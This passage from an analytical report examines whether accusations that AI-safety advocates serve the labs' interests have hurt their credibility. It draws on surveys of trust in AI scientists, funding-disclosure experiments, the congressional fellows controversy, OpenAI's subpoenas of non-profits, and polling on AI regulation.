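An earlier survey, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. The interviewers quoted Elon Musk's statement that AI is a greater danger than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage it. The warning persuaded many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the technology he warned about. This objection is closer to a charge of hypocrisy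 than of regulatory capture, and Musk is so well known for other reasons that the answers may be a poor guide to how people see Altman or Amodei.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Independent advocates often rely on scientists, so it matters whether the public regards AI scientists as independent too. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared perceptions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. In a national panel of American adults, 1,538 people answered questions on climate science in November 2023, 1,555 answered questions on AI and general science in February 2024, and 1,716 took part in February 2025. They rated each group on 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable.

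| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Able to overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored lower on every item in the table, but the gap in trustworthiness was more than twice the gap in competence. People seem to doubt AI scientists' honesty and judgement more than their skill. In the first year's results, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists credibility slips* (2024), 23% agreed that AI scientists "provide unbiased conclusions in their area of inquiry" and 38% disagreed. 12% had a great deal or a lot of trust in AI scientists to act in their best interest, compared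 with 39% for climate scientists.

The study did not ask about Hinton and Bengio, though its result looks bad for them. A respondent who heard "scientists studying AI" could have pictured a professor or an OpenAI employee, and the survey did not ask what the bias was or who paid for it. A respondent might even have meant a bias in favour of AI, which would make a scientist's warning about AI more persuasive.

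The timing suggests that the accusation of regulatory capture did not cause the low ratings. AI scientists' trustworthiness score barely changed between 2024 and 2025, from 2.99 to 2.97, although investors and companies fought SB 1047 in the year between the two surveys and repeated the accusation many times. The accusation could have lowered trust in 2023, before the first survey on AI, but repeating it did not noticeably lower trust further.

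Politics also explained very little of the variation in 2025. Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points above conservatives on average, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. That may have changed, because Vance gave his speech in Paris the same month and Sacks attacked Anthropic later that year. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

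Walter and colleagues also tested whether these opinions predicted support for federal spending on AI research. People who thought AI scientists were credible, prudent or useful were more willing to support the spending. After accounting for those views, the researchers found that thinking AI scientists were unbiased made no measurable difference in either year. This suggests that a reputation for bias may do less harm than one might expect, although supporting research funding is not the same as supporting safety rules.

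### Experiments that changed the messenger

To learn whether people would react differently to the same warning from someone else, researchers have to assign messengers at random, which an ordinary survey doesn't do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA institute in Bonn. One group read nothing. The other four each read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist that presented AI as either good or bad for the environment.

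The content of the text had a large effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points with either messenger. People who read the negative text also expected AI to be worse for humanity in general. But the messenger made a reliable difference to only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance.

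The experiment leaves open whether people care who warns them about AI. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions had scientific authority behind them, and neither messenger had money at stake. The experiment also concerned electricity use, which people may find easier to believe in than the end of humanity.

A less rigorous study tested messages closer to the labs' own warnings. The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei as reasons to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men with the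 story of the break-in at Hugging Face. People who had treated the danger as conjecture now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Dropping the executives therefore may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the test suggests that advocates would do better to describe an incident than to quote a chief executive. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the executives' warnings may not have helped the advocates much.

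### What disclosing a financial interest does

The evidence on financial interest is better in medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and source of funding. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had. The doctors marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones.

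An AI researcher who discloses money from a lab will probably lose credibility in a similar way, however good the work is. The doctors' reaction was partly reasonable, since companies have sometimes hidden unfavourable results. But the doctors could see how well each trial was designed, and they still trusted even the best ones less when a company had funded them.

Other people react too little to a disclosed conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did, apparently because disclosure made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. The guessers who knew allowed for the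 bias, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate as a result. Disclosure can therefore leave listeners worse off if it changes what the speaker says.

Campaigning for a policy does not necessarily damage a scientist's reputation. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans one of several statements by a fictional climate scientist, some of which only reported a finding while others called for action. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. An AI scientist who asks for safety rules might likewise lose little credibility, though the study did not involve money.

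No published trial seems to have tested the accusation itself. Such a trial would give everybody the same warning from a university scientist, and then tell a random half that these warnings help AI companies shut out their competitors. The researchers could compare how many people in each half believed the scientist and how many wanted regulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of d in a proportion p, they would need roughly

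n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people in each half. If about 50% would otherwise believe the scientist and the accusation lowered that by 5 percentage points, each half would need about 1,600 people. A polling firm could manage that in a few days.

No trial seems to have tested the accusation on legislators, whose opinions matter most here. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part, split into two groups of about 267, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. If a fifth of them answered, the effect would have to be at least about 27 points. Researchers could recruit state legislators or congressional staff instead, but for now the evidence about politicians has to come from particular cases.

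### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that a network of donors was paying for AI advisers in Washington. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had financed the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of fellows who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article said the network was steering legislators to focus on distant catastrophes and to favour licences that would suit the leading labs.

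Open Philanthropy did have ties to the labs. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, then joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A senator who took on a Horizon fellow had good reason to want to know about these ties.

But the accusation was about the fellows, and these facts about the donor don't show that a lab chose any of them, paid them or told them what to recommend. A fellow might not even have known about the investment. The better objection is that a donor who believes in catastrophic risk will tend to fund people who take it seriously, so a busy office may hear about it more often than it otherwise would. Voters may reasonably dislike that kind of influence, but the donor could have had the same influence without owning a share in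 any AI company.

A second *Politico* report that December described a much more direct link between the companies and Congress. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. The 2023 hearings had shown that these companies disagreed about licensing, so the fellows could hardly have served all of them by favouring it. If independence is judged by funding, though, the association's fellows were less independent than Horizon's.

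The reports did little visible harm to the advocates. Biden signed his executive order 17 days after the first report, too soon for the report to have had much effect on it, and Horizon kept placing fellows in later years. The clearest sign of trouble came in December 2023, when leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties questioned how the government's standards agency was choosing outside groups to work on AI safety. They complained that researchers in the field tended to cite one another and lacked criticism from outside experts. This complaint was about the quality of the research, and the committee might have made it even if *Politico* had published nothing.

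### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks's phrase echoes President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex", in which the armed forces and weapons makers both gain from high military spending. It implies that donors, non-profits and AI labs all gain from fear of AI, and that when any of them calls for a slowdown, all of them benefit.

Some of the links he might point to are real. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute and also led Anthropic's first large round of investment. Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, so that group is not independent of lab funding, whatever its leaders believe.

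The charge fails when it assumes that everyone in the network has the same interest. The Future of Life Institute's safety index gave Anthropic the best overall grade in 2024 and 2025, but those grades were only a C and a C+. In 2026 the institute's reviewers also faulted Anthropic, among others, for weakening or dropping promises to pause development, despite Tallinn's connection to both organisations. Coxon gave up his job to ask for a pause that his employer did not want. Anthropic's head of alignment science replied by agreeing that AI could kill humanity, according to Axios, but still works at the company Coxon left. Sharing a donor or a fear can explain why people know one another, but it doesn't show that they want the same law.

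Sacks has not always said that the labs benefit from their warnings. In March 2026, Axios reported, he complained that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll at the time had a positive view of AI. If executives are making their own product unpopular, their warnings are not obviously a successful scheme.

President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China, according to ABC News, but it is hard to find a decision that this phrase changed. He had revoked Biden's order on AI long before Coxon resigned or Amodei asked for a slowdown. Trump's own voters were not persuaded. In the Politico poll, taken the same month, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44% wanted development paused, against 40% who wanted it to continue.

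The suspicion affected press coverage. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 27 September opened with the question of what the "tech titans" had to gain. It quoted Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complaining that existential risk was again drawing attention away from the use of AI in war. Still, the report treated Coxon's warning as separate from the companies' and said that their aims might not match his. Readers who see only the headline may not make that distinction.

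### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI made a similar accusation in 2025, except that it suspected advocates of working for a competitor. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company from changing its non-profit structure, and during the case OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised the change. It wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing them.

The best-known recipient of a subpoena was Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported SB 53. He wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his door at dinner time. It covered his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit supporting Musk's side on the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this made it reasonable to ask who was funding Encode, and Calvin replied that Musk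 was not.

Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so OpenAI could fairly ask whether he had paid for it. But OpenAI also asked for messages about a state safety bill, which had little to do with its corporate structure, the issue in the lawsuit. Musk had donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. That was a stronger financial link than any OpenAI showed between him and Encode, but a ten-year-old gift is weak evidence that he was directing the institute in 2025.

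The subpoenas are the one case in which the accusation plainly harmed more than advocates' reputations. Small groups had to find lawyers and search their files. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, said that insurers became unwilling to cover it. The episode probably damaged OpenAI's credibility rather than the advocates'. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that it "doesn't seem great". The subpoenas also didn't stop the laws that Encode wanted. Newsom had signed SB 53 less than two weeks before Calvin told his story, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act two months after it.

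The episode is also some evidence against the view that advocates such as Encode serve the labs, because companies do not usually send a sheriff's deputy to the home of someone who is helping them.

### How advocates showed their independence

Some advocates refuse the labs' money. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it has used free access and computing credits from them, and it could not do much of its work without access to their models. A group can therefore be financially independent of a lab and still have reason to stay on good terms with it.

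Others publish the names of their donors. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says that most of its endowment came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In theory, disclosing donors should make their warnings more persuasive, as in the likelihood-ratio example, but only if the list is reassuring. A donor who also owns shares in Anthropic may make readers more suspicious, and the medical trial suggests that many would then discount even excellent work.

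Advocates' opposition to the labs' own proposals is more persuasive evidence of independence, since a hidden ally would have little reason to oppose them. Calvin and other advocates criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, and Anthropic agreed to revise it. In May 2023, Altman and Amodei signed the same sentence about extinction as Hinton and Bengio. But the heads of the leading labs did not join Hinton and Bengio in signing the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

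Bengio went further in October 2026 and called on people to leave the labs. This goes directly against the companies' interests, because they compete fiercely for skilled researchers. It could also hurt the cause, since the people most likely to listen are those who worry most about safety, and the labs would have fewer of them.

It is unknown whether any of this has made the advocates more credible, because the autumn pollsters did not ask about them separately from the companies. Anthropic's retreat shows that it took its critics seriously, which matters a good deal in practice, but it already knew who they were and did not need convincing that they were independent.

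### Signs of lasting damage

Public support for regulation has not fallen. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. In the spring, 65% had said "too little", a difference small enough to be chance. Among Republicans, whose leaders had made the accusation most loudly, 58% said "too little" and 9% said "too much".

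Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39%. If suspicion of the companies were discrediting the case for regulation, one would expect support for regulation to have fallen too, but it didn't. Still, two trends over about a year can't rule out a smaller effect hidden by other events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the labs' own calls for a slowdown, which would both have increased support.

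The laws support the same conclusion. California and New York passed rules on catastrophic risk after two years of complaints about regulatory capture, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking such laws. Newsom gave several reasons for vetoing SB 1047, but he did not claim that its sponsors were working for the labs. The accusation may have weakened these laws, but the companies were asking for weaker laws throughout, which is a simpler explanation for most of the weakening.

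The accusation could have done more harm in Congress without leaving much trace, because a legislator who privately decides that AI safety is a corporate plot can just decline to act. Such a legislator might face little pressure from voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The survey ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so the 6% figure may have risen since. If it has not, a member of Congress who dismisses the advocates as the labs' helpers would lose few votes, even though most voters want the rules the advocates are asking for.
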